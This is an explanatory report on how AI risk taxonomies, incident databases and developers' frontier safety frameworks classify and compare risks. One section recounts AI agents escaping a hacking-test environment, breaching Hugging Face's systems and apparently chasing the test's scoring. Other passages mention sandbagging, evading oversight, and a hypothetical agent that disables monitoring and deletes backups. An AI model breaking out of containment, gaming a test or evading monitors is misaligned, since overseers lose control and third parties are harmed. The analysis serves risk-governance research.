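A gap is false when a document appears to miss a risk that it covers under a different unit. For example, a consumer agency might publish a leaflet about people who lose money to impersonators, and a laboratory might publish a paper on voice cloning. A reader who compares them with the manufacturer's register will find that the leaflet fills only the fraud row and the paper only the voice cloning row. Each seems to miss two-thirds of the subject and to have nothing in common with the other, although both are about the same phone calls. A row can also look covered when it isn't. A policy that forbids "misuse" fills the misuse row even if its writers never thought about fraud.

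Published comparisons can show false gaps. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, set out nine types of harm and marked which of them eight other taxonomies covered. Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks, which is arranged by who is accountable, is marked as covering four of the nine, but not physical harm. Risks on that scale would presumably injure some people, so the gap probably arises because a taxonomy arranged by accountability has no heading for injuries.

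The MIT taxonomy has gaps of this kind too. Simon Mylius needed an extra scale for harm when he built a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents into the MIT classifications. His paper, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), explains that the Domain Taxonomy covers types of risk and has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. A crash caused by unreliable driving software would go under "lack of capability or robustness", and the label would not show that anyone was hurt. Yet *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) places the same taxonomy among those that classify incidents by the harm they produce, so readers may disagree about whether harm is missing from it.

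This caveat applies to the MIT coverage figures. Slattery and colleagues report that the documents in their collection cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. They conclude that existing frameworks are generally partial and may leave significant gaps in risk management.

The figures do show which topics lists of AI risks tend to cover. Only 3% of the documents mention AI welfare, and that gap is probably real, since the topic wouldn't fit under any other subdomain. Multi-agent risks appear in 7%, which is harder to interpret because a document could have covered some of them as security weaknesses.

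The figures don't measure how many dangers a document overlooks. Only four to eleven of the subdomains name harms, so a complete list of harms would still score between 4 and 11, and the average of 8 falls in that range. The coding also lowers the scores of short documents. Each entry gets one subdomain, so a document with five broad entries can cover five subdomains at most, and the 13% of entries that the coders did not place in any subdomain add nothing to a document's score. A low score can come from a narrow unit, a short list or a real omission. To tell these apart, somebody would have to check whether a reader could have anticipated a particular scenario, such as the cloned voice, from the document.

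### How often coders agree

One reviewer classified each risk in the MIT repository, and outside coders have not formally validated the classifications, so nobody knows how often a second person would choose the same subdomain. The available evidence on agreement between coders is about incidents, which are easier to check than risks because they have already happened, and most of it comes from small tests.

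MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot by the repository's own team, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research and eight language models independently classified the same ten incidents. For scales with a natural order, the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of harm. For the MIT classifications, the team counted exact matches. Most models came close to the human level on domains, some fell about one incident short of it on subdomains, and all of them exceeded it on the causal classification.

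With ten incidents, one changed answer moves a score by ten percentage points. The models also had an easier test than the people in one respect, because the team compared each model with the labels that two reviewers settled on after discussion, while the human baseline is the agreement between those reviewers before they talked. Mixed units cannot explain all the disagreement, because agreement was lower on severity than on the legal risk level, even though the severity scale rates only harms, of ten types.

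In RiskNet's larger test, two experts independently reviewed labels for 2,285 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.74, which most people would call substantial. But a language model had drafted the labels, and people who correct the same draft tend to agree more than people who label from scratch. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues then trained did worse on finer categories. Its F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds, was 0.67 for domains and 0.58 for subdomains, where 1 is perfect. When every subdomain counted equally, however rare, the subdomain score fell to 0.37. Models given only instructions, without training on the labeled incidents, scored about 0.1 or less on subdomains.

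These figures don't show how much of the trouble comes from the units. Two other studies offer slightly better evidence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, each classified by harm and by failure mode, meaning how the system went wrong. On a random sample of 150, agreement between coders was acceptable for harms and only moderate for failure modes. That would make sense if the coders worked from news stories, because reporters usually know who was hurt but often have to guess what went wrong inside the system.

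The other study, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), reports perfect agreement between its author and an engineer at Meta, who sorted the same 20 incidents into classes. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations. These belonged in the hallucination class by mechanism and in the legal liability class by consequence. The engineer noticed the ambiguity and still chose the same class as the author. The paper presents the agreement as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but the two raters could have agreed because they happened to settle ambiguous cases in the same way. A third rater could have followed the same definitions and chosen the other class.

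People disagree even on a much simpler task. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raters judged whether incidents matched a given topic. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Between a model and a person, it was 0.69 and 0.81, respectively. The paper calls this a sanity check because there were at most six pairs of people for each topic. It also sets aside one perfect score because the model may have seen the answers.

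Coders can also record their disagreements. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has three language models vote on which of 20 security entries each of 6,639 incidents belongs to, or whether it is out of scope. Incidents on which the models can't agree go into a separate tier, so readers can see which counts are uncertain. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

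### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of the restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, they reached solutions to the test before Hugging Face detected and contained them. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

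The MIT Causal Taxonomy classifies this event on three variables, and careful coders could differ on each. They could code the entity as AI because the AI did the breaking in, or as human because people ran the test with inadequate barriers. They could also choose "other", which covers risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI.

How a coder classifies intent depends on how they classify entity. A risk is intentional if it results from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the definition doesn't specify whose goal. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. For the agents, the break-in was a means to an end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in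 its August 2026 investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. So a coder who blames the people will probably choose "unintentional", while one who blames the agents can defend "intentional".

Timing is no easier to classify. The event happened during testing, which suggests "pre-deployment", but OpenAI had already released some of the models involved, and the AI Incident Database lists the company as both developer and deployer. The MIT coders could choose "other", but RiskNet's annotators would have to choose between pre-deployment and post-deployment, because its eight causal types allow only two options each for entity, intent and timing.

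At least five subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy fit. The table lists each one's unit, as assigned in the previous section, with a reason for and against.

| Subdomain | Unit | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Property | The agents got out through a flaw in the software around the test | The main victim was another company's infrastructure |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, mass harm | Event | It was a cyberattack | The domain is for malicious actors, and the description is about people using AI |
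| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Property | The agents acted against their developer's wishes | The goal itself may have come from the test |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Capability | The description includes cyber-offense | The description is about the potential for mass harm |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Event | The agents coordinated with one another | A single agent might have done the same |

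If only one label is allowed, 7.1 seems the best choice. Its description mentions reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and covers systems that use dangerous capabilities in the process. A coder who sees only the titles might well choose 4.2, because only its title contains the word "cyberattacks". The break-in would then add to the year's total for malicious actors and misuse, and a policymaker would draw a different lesson from it than from a developer's failure to control its system.

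None of the five subdomains is a harm. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. The Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain for this extra work.

The AI Incident Database has one record of the event, based on 12 reports. The record lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties and shows no labels from the MIT classifications or the other taxonomies that the database hosts.

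At least seven entries in the OECD's monitor, dated between 21 July and 6 August, concern the break-in, although one also covers related cases. Software writes the justification for each entry. One entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure. Another, dated four days later, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), lists harm to property and disruption, with the tags "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". A third, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), adds potential harm to communities and attributes the breach to both misuse and malfunction, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 puts in separate groups.

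The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, mentions breaches at several companies but says that "no direct harm has occurred yet". Under the OECD's definitions, that would make the event a hazard, while the earlier entries describe an incident. Nothing about the break-in had changed. The entries differ because the software starts from different news articles and each time classifies unauthorized access anew, either as a harm or only as an event that could lead to one.

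When articles within one entry are classified differently, the entry takes the majority classification. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the example of an incident with three articles, two of which the software classifies as describing a hazard. The entry is then classified as a hazard, even if people were harmed.

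## Comparing developers' threat models when their units differ

Readers who find two different labels for the Hugging Face break-in can look at the incident and see that both describe the same event. They can rarely do this for the dangers AI developers plan for, because most of those dangers have not happened. The companies that build the most capable models publish these plans as frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks each company tests its models for, the results that would trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. Each risk has a threat model behind it, but the published text often contains little more than a heading and a threshold.

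### Two places to start

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how the industry body's six member companies write their frameworks. In June 2025, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

According to the survey, analysts can begin threat modeling with a situation that could turn catastrophic, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and examine how a model might help bring it about. They can also start from what a model can do and work out how people might misuse it or how it might cause harm by accident. The Forum thinks effective threat modeling usually combines the two approaches.

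An analyst's starting point affects the published list because it easily becomes the label. Two analysts may trace the same steps, but one who starts from a market crash will probably file the result under financial disruption, while one who starts from a model's skill at finding software flaws will file it under that skill.

The Forum also distinguishes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. If a model crosses it, the company applies an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. The capability threshold concerns only the model, whereas the deployment threshold concerns the remaining risk, which also depends on the safeguards and on how well society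 could cope.

The Forum names three domains on which consensus is emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior" threats. CBRN is a category of weapons, a cyberattack is an event, and autonomous behavior is something a system does. The Forum's examples of autonomous behavior also mix units. One example, an AI system pursuing objectives that emerged in training, describes a propensity, and another, a system that fully automates AI research, describes a capability. The Forum adds that this domain has no historical precedents or established assessment methods.

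Every member covers at least two of the three domains, so any two members share at least one. They may share only one, and members that cover the same domain may still have different threat models.

### What each developer tracks

Google tracks capability levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April and was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Lower "Tracked Capability Levels" cover significant but not severe harm. Rijo counts five critical levels and two tracked ones.

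One of the seven, the first level for accelerating AI research, describes an event and its outcome rather than a capability in the sense of the four questions from the first section. A model reaches it if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. The neighboring automation level is a capability, because a model reaches it if it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, whether or not Google ever replaces a team.

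Google also has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in. The definition leaves out the model's propensities, which Google considers later. Google may accept a model that has reached the level if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

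OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its approach to severe risks, describes its tracked categories as "areas of frontier capability". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second group covers risks that researchers understand less well. It includes autonomous replication, which is a capability, and sandbagging, a behavior in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

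On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting this framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing version to classify its model Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. Its four risk categories are cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The description of loss of control includes a situation (nobody can reliably shut the model down), a behavior (the model evades its developer's controls) and events with victims (conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it). OpenAI defines the risk tiers below these categories by what a model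 could help someone do or could do on its own, so the tiers are mostly capabilities, though the categories are mixed.

OpenAI warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so even a comparison within one company has to specify which framework it refers to.

In 2025, **Meta** started from outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it concentrated on "net new" outcomes, which people could not already bring about with existing tools, including other companies' models. It then identified the capabilities essential to each threat scenario, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology for a scenario leading to a biological weapon. Meta rated a model's risk in its planned release setting as moderate, high or critical.

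In April 2026 Meta published a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls significantly updated and more rigorous. Some of the framework's categories are fields of danger, such as chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity, which Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* names among the catastrophic risk domains. Meta also still grades risk in a particular setting. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* puts that model within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold when deployed in Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

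These grades fit a method that starts from outcomes, but a company could assign the same grades by starting from capabilities and then considering the setting. The change of framework therefore doesn't establish whether Meta still starts from outcomes.

**Anthropic** tracked capability thresholds in 2025, according to the Forum, but the goals it publishes for its own safety work use a different unit. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as many ways past Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic reports completing the goal on 6 October.

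The goal covers a field of weapons, but it measures how well Anthropic can test a safeguard. Comparing it with other companies' safeguard tests is useful. Comparing it with Google's CBRN level would be a mistake, because a company can have excellent filters on a very capable model.

Developers' risk ratings can also measure different things. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, while Meta had already rated its Muse Spark Contemplating model "moderate or lower risk". OpenAI's rating describes a capability that calls for stronger safeguards, and Meta's describes the risk that remains in one product after safeguards. A model with Astra's abilities could in principle get Meta's lower rating if its safeguards were good enough. The two ratings alone therefore don't show whose model is more capable or whose product is safer.

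### Cyberattacks in the published thresholds

The table shows Google's and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks, with the Forum's description of the domain for comparison. A blank cell means that the threshold's wording does not specify that part of the chain.

| Threshold or domain | Actor | Capability | Event | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | | Gives enough help with attacks to cause the harm | High-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
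| OpenAI, governance framework, tier 2 | Small organizations | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Cyber operations on a larger scale | |
| OpenAI, governance framework, tier 3 | | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Attacks on well-protected targets | |
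| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | | |
| Frontier Model Forum, cyber domain | Threat actors | Helps to find flaws, develop exploits and carry out sophisticated attacks | Attacks on critical systems, possibly several at once | Disruption of essential services, with economic and social consequences |

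The wording for the Critical level comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which explains the threshold in plain terms. The table has no rows for Meta or Anthropic. Meta tests its models for cyber risks, so a row of blanks would wrongly suggest that it ignores them, and the heading "cybersecurity" alone doesn't fill any of the four columns. This comparison doesn't establish what the two companies' 2026 frameworks require for cybersecurity.

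The capabilities in the two OpenAI frameworks are easy to compare. Tier 3 and the Critical level both involve unknown flaws, many well-protected systems and little or no human guidance, so a model that reaches one will probably reach the other. Google's level is harder to compare because Google defines the capability by its result, counting a model's help as sufficient if it leads to additional harm at severe scale. Google has developed specific scenarios for each domain, and an outsider would need the cyber scenarios to judge whether a model at OpenAI's tier 2 would reach Google's level.

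Harms are easy to compare when they are given numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm for its governance framework as a whole, not for each tier, and the definition includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, where a catastrophic event causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. A $5 billion outage would be severe under OpenAI's definition but would fall short of the Forum's scale, and this comparison requires no knowledge of the models. Google's threshold refers to "severe scale" but includes no figure, so the same outage can't be classified under it without more information.

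The actor column is the weakest part of the comparison. OpenAI's tier 2 mentions small organizations, but Google's cyber level names no actor. Google does mention "well-resourced state actors" beside the level, where it explains how securely a company should store such a model. In that passage, states are possible thieves of the model, not the attackers in the threat model. Copying the phrase into the actor column would suggest that the level is meant to guard against state attacks on power grids, which its definition doesn't support.

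The CBRN thresholds are easier to compare. Google's critical level concerns actors with low to medium resources, and OpenAI's tier 2 concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background. These groups overlap, but Google defines its group by resources and OpenAI by training, so a wealthy cult with no chemist might fit OpenAI's description but not Google's.

### The same capability against different baselines

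Google's misuse thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. Uplift depends on the baseline a company chooses. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its CBRN tier 2, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. The Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline before taking safeguards into account, while Meta's baseline included other companies' current models.

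Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 6% with models already on the market, and 8% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 7 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 2 points over the models on the market. Two companies could run the same test on the same model, get the same 8%, and disagree about whether the model crosses a 5-point threshold if they used these different baselines.

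The Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". If five successive models each add 2 points to the success rate, no single release crosses the threshold, but the rate has risen by 10 points. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it makes a company responsible for abilities that anyone can already get elsewhere. Companies therefore have to agree on the baseline as well as the unit before they can compare uplift.

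### Three shared chains and no shared label

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have each studied the same three threats. Alder started from capabilities and Birch from harms, and each labeled the threats accordingly.

| Chain | Alder's label | Birch's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals use a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and lock the patient records for ransom, and patients get treatment late | Finding software flaws | Injury |
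| A swindler has a model conduct hundreds of online romances at once, and the victims send money | Persuasion | Financial loss |
| An AI agent with orders to free up disk space switches off a monitoring program and deletes a firm's only backups | Evading monitoring | Loss of data |

A common measure of overlap divides the number of entries two lists share by the number of distinct entries across both. This gives 0/6 = 0 for the labels and 3/3 = 1 for the chains. Anyone who sees only the labels will conclude that the two companies studied entirely different threats, when they studied the same ones.

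An auditor might then ask each company to add the other's three entries. Both would then have six entries for three threats, the same kind of double counting as in the manufacturer's register.

Guessing which labels belong together would be risky. Three capabilities can be paired one-to-one with three harms in six ways, and several of them make sense. Persuasion could lead to injury if a criminal uses it to get a password from a nurse, and evading monitoring could lead to financial loss if a trading program does it. Only the descriptions of the causal chains show which pairing is right.

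The companies could solve this without agreeing on a unit. If Alder wrote the harm beside each of its capabilities, anyone could match the two lists within a minute, and Alder could keep its own headings. Real frameworks would be harder to match because one capability often leads to several harms and a match may be only partial, but a formal mapping can record such cases.

### One shared label and two different chains

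The opposite mistake is harder to notice because people have no reason to look further when the labels match. Two other invented developers, Cedar and Elm, both list "cyber" as a severe risk.

| | Cedar | Elm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | A skilled team working for a government | A person with no technical training |
| Capability | Finding flaws that experts have missed | Writing working code and convincing text on request |
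| Event | An attack on the software that controls a power grid | A fake online shop that collects payments |
| Harm | A two-day power cut that costs €2 billion | 5,000 buyers lose €300 each, or €1.5 million in total |
| Test | The model has to break into well-protected systems | Untrained volunteers try to build such a shop in an afternoon |
| Safeguard | Only vetted customers get the advanced hacking features | The company closes accounts that produce fake shops |

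If both companies tested the same model, Cedar might correctly report that it had not reached the cyber threshold, and Elm might correctly report that it had. A journalist who saw both reports could easily write that the experts disagreed, or that Elm had found a danger that Cedar had missed.

Suppose instead that both developers find a model to be below the threshold. Cedar's result shows little about fraud, since a model that can't break into a power grid may still be very good at creating fake shops. Elm's result is somewhat more informative about the grid, because a model that can't help an amateur write a simple website is unlikely to help a government's hackers much. It isn't conclusive, though, because Elm's volunteers may have failed by writing poor prompts, and a skilled team would write better ones.

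The label also hides a large difference in size. About 1,300 of Elm's shops would do as much financial damage as one of Cedar's power cuts. Copying Cedar's safeguard would do almost nothing against Elm's threat, since the swindler never needed the advanced hacking features.

Real frameworks are more alike than Cedar and Elm, but they contain both ideas. The Forum writes that developers typically test whether a model could enable new attacks that get past current defenses, or whether it greatly reduces the expertise that sophisticated operations require. The first would let people do what even experts can't do yet, and the second would let more people do what experts already do. OpenAI's governance framework has a tier for each. Tier 2 is largely about small organizations doing more, and tier 3 is about a model doing new things by itself. A headline that a model has "crossed a cyber threshold"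 could refer to either kind of change.

### Why developers test capabilities

The main argument for using capabilities as the unit is that a company can test for them before anyone is harmed. It would be indefensible to wait for a biological weapon to cause harm before classifying that harm. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company that agrees to add certain safeguards if a model reaches some ability avoids both spending on them too early and adding them too late. Such a rule can cover dangers that have never materialized.

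Developers have two other reasons to use capabilities as the unit. They can run their own models through thousands of exercises, whereas they cannot know what a foreign government's hackers intend. Also, because one capability can lead to many harms, a list of capabilities can be much shorter than a list of harms. For example, a test of how well a model finds software flaws is relevant to hospitals, banks and power grids.

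Defenders can also point out that capability thresholds take the rest of the chain (actor, event and harm) into account. Google starts from paths to severe harm and works back to the capabilities those paths require.

Nobody can work backward from a capability to the chain the company had in mind, because different chains can require the same capability. If a developer reports that its model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises, Cedar would want to know whether the exercises resemble a power grid, and Elm would want to know whether an amateur could have found the same answers. The score would also be the same whether the developer sold the model to five banks or gave it to everyone.

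Companies evidently need information beyond capability scores when they decide whether to release a model. Google's factors for judging the remaining risk include the scale of the deployment, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. Meta's grades depend on the setting. The same information would help outsiders compare the companies' decisions.

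*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that frontier safety frameworks often leave implicit what the company means by risk, why it chose a threshold, and how test results translate into severity and likelihood. It recommends that future standards explicitly tie each threshold to severity and likelihood. In the safety tradition's terms, a threshold without that link measures a hazard rather than a risk.

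The claim that companies can test capabilities in advance also has limits, some of which the companies acknowledge:

- OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later bring out more of a model's ability. It has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold just because it could not rule it out.
- OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation better than tests beforehand, and it has set no tiers for that category.
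- Developers can't fully study the design of nuclear weapons outside classified settings, so OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats.
- Google's level for accelerating AI research depends on what a model has already done, and Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a further exception, because a capability test is what led to it.

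The case for using capabilities as the unit is strongest for biological weapons, since even one attack could be intolerable and there are few incidents to learn from. It is weaker for fraud and manipulation, which happen constantly on a smaller scale. A company can learn about them from complaints and closed accounts, and a laboratory test is a poor substitute for evidence from thousands of actual victims.

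The reply about missing information is therefore an argument against publishing a capability threshold on its own, and only weakly an argument against testing capabilities. A developer could keep the capability as the trigger for its safeguards and add one sentence for each threat model behind it, covering who would use the capability, what they would do and who would be harmed.

Security is the best reason for leaving such sentences out, since a detailed threat model for a biological weapon is partly a set of instructions. But it justifies withholding the steps of an attack much more than it justifies withholding the attacker and the outcome. "A small group without training spreads a known disease in a city" doesn't help an attacker, and it is enough to show readers whether two companies mean the same threat. OpenAI and Google already publish some of these details in their CBRN thresholds,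 which suggests that a short description of the actor is not too dangerous to publish.

### What existing comparisons compare

Researchers have mostly compared developers' frameworks by the parts of a policy. Ziosi and colleagues examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta against international standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC Guide 51. Their unit is the step in risk management: who is responsible, which criteria the company applies, and how it identifies, analyzes, evaluates and treats risks. That suits their aim of advising the people who write standards for frontier AI.

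METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA. It reviews the components their policies share, beginning with capability thresholds, which it describes as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A company writing its first policy can use the paper to see what a policy usually contains.

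Neither arrangement is designed to show whether two companies are guarding against the same threat. Cedar and Elm would look alike in both, because each has a cyber threshold, a test and a safeguard, and each could follow every step of ISO 31000. Alder and Birch would look less alike than they are when compared by capability thresholds, since Alder's framework has three and Birch's has none.

To improve risk management, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards have developers specify which elements they consider when they identify risks, such as sources, potential events, outcomes and impacts. If developers then published those elements for each threshold, their threat models would be easier to compare, and most of the blank cells in the cyber table could be filled in. The actor would still need its own column, because a list of sources might include the model's capability but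 not who is using it.

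## Mapping one catalog onto another

A mapping is a table that pairs entries from one catalog with entries from another. Many mappings don't specify how the two entries in a pair correspond. A crosswalk hosted by NIST pairs "Govern", one of the four functions in NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, with a series of clauses from an ISO/IEC standard, including "Leadership and commitment" and "Allocating resources". The clauses could be parts of the function or steps that support it. The difference matters little here because both documents describe what an organization should do, but it matters more when one entry names a capability and the other a harm.

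### The five match types

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a vocabulary for describing thesauri and classification schemes. The *SKOS Reference* defines five types of match between entries in different schemes.

| Match from A to B | Meaning | From B to A | If B has the same match to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | People can, with high confidence, use A and B interchangeably in a wide range of searches | Exact | A is an exact match to C |
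| Close | People can use A and B interchangeably in some searches | Close | Nothing follows about A and C |
| Broad | B is broader than A | Narrow | C is indirectly broader than A |
| Narrow | B is narrower than A | Broad | C is indirectly narrower than A |
| Related | A and B are associated in some other way | Related | Nothing follows about A and C |

Whether two entries are an exact or close match depends on whether people who search for one would be satisfied with the other. This standard is lower than having the same meaning, and much lower than what counting requires.

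### Linking two catalogs through a third

The last column matters because comparing every pair of catalogs is a lot of work. Nineteen catalogs form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. If one of them serves as a hub, 18 mappings connect them all, but nobody has compared the other 153 pairs directly. Matches inferred through the hub may not hold. Even if an entry in catalog A matches one in B, and that one matches an entry in C, the entries in A and C may not match each other.

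Under SKOS, W3C's standard for linking vocabularies, if A matches B and B matches C, it follows that A matches C only when both matches are exact. W3C excluded close matches from this rule to avoid "compound errors" when mappings are combined across several catalogs. An exact match followed by a broad match doesn't formally imply a broad match either.

Suppose that 90% of close matches are good enough for some purpose, and that the errors are independent. Both links in a series of two will then be good 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Even two good links can connect entries that have little to do with each other:

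- Catalog A lists "opacity".
- Catalog B lists "lack of transparency", which covers opaque systems as well as recordings that carry no mark showing that a machine made them. A close match from A to B is reasonable.
- Catalog C lists "impersonation fraud". The person mapping B to C thinks of unmarked recordings and chooses "related", which is also reasonable.

Mapping A to C through B links opacity to impersonation fraud, although opacity wasn't the reason the grandmother was deceived in the cloned-voice case. The voice would still have sounded like her grandson's if the engineers could have explained every sound the service produced. A company that relied on this link might buy software for explaining its model and record it as protection against fraud.

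### Why the types fail across units

None of the five types describes the link between "fraud" and "voice cloning". A broader entry has to include everything in the narrower one, but fraud also includes forged invoices, and voice cloning also includes audiobooks. A close match might suit a document search, since a reader interested in fraud may also want to read about voice cloning. But an auditor who used the same match to count frauds would include the audiobooks.

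The remaining option, "related", is accurate but too vague. A related match is the same in both directions, so it doesn't record that voice cloning can lead to fraud. The same label also covers a harm and its remedy, or two harms that tend to occur together.

SKOS allows people to add more precise link types. One of W3C's examples defines "cause" and "effect" as special kinds of the "related" link, each the inverse of the other. A mapper could define "can lead to" in the same way, and software that supports only the standard types would still treat it as "related". But W3C offers this only as an illustration, so two mappers who each add a causal type would have to agree on its meaning. A catalog that used such links throughout would come close to recording whole causal chains.

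### The Eticas taxonomy

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), now in version 3.0.0, uses these match types to map 70 subcategories, grouped into 10 categories, to 18 outside frameworks. All three work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and disclose the commercial interest. Eticas publishes the established part of the taxonomy for free and keeps most of its testing methods private, so it benefits if readers conclude that a list alone is not enough for an audit.

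Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most taxonomies conflate risks with mechanisms and with causes or interventions. They define risks as abstract harms and mechanisms as the ways a risk shows itself. In their example, a catalog lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. They don't report how many catalogs do this, though the mixed units in the MIT and NIST lists support their claim. Their distinction is also hard to apply, because they call dataset bias a mechanism but unrepresentative training data a cause, and the two are nearly the same.

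In the Eticas taxonomy, a subcategory names a risk, and a separate field lists its mechanisms. The subcategory on disparate impact, meaning systematically worse outcomes for protected groups, has four:

- compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several such groups
- designs that exclude people with disabilities
- worse service for some groups
- unequal distribution of jobs, credit and other opportunities

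Most of these are forms of the harm, not steps that lead to it. An auditor can use them to decide where to look for unequal outcomes, but not to identify what produced those outcomes.

The mechanism field is more useful for leaked personal data. A system can reveal data that somebody entered while using it (disclosure) or repeat personal data from its training (memorization). Eticas grades severity from 0 to 5, and the top grade starts at a leak rate of 30% for memorization and 60% for disclosure, so a rate of 40% would get the top grade only for memorization. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by saying that users who enter data have some awareness of the exposure, which is missing when a model repeats its training data.

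The disclosure scale has been applied to published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. Two auditors who both report on "disclosure" can at least tell that their percentages concern the same route to a leak. Eticas publishes the mechanisms only for its worked examples, so auditors can't do this for most of the taxonomy.

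The mechanisms field also leaves the main list with mixed units. Among the top-level categories, Environmental Impact is a harm, Transparency and Explainability concerns a property of systems (operating without adequate explanation), and Governance concerns causes (inadequate structures and processes).

### An exact match between a leak and a control

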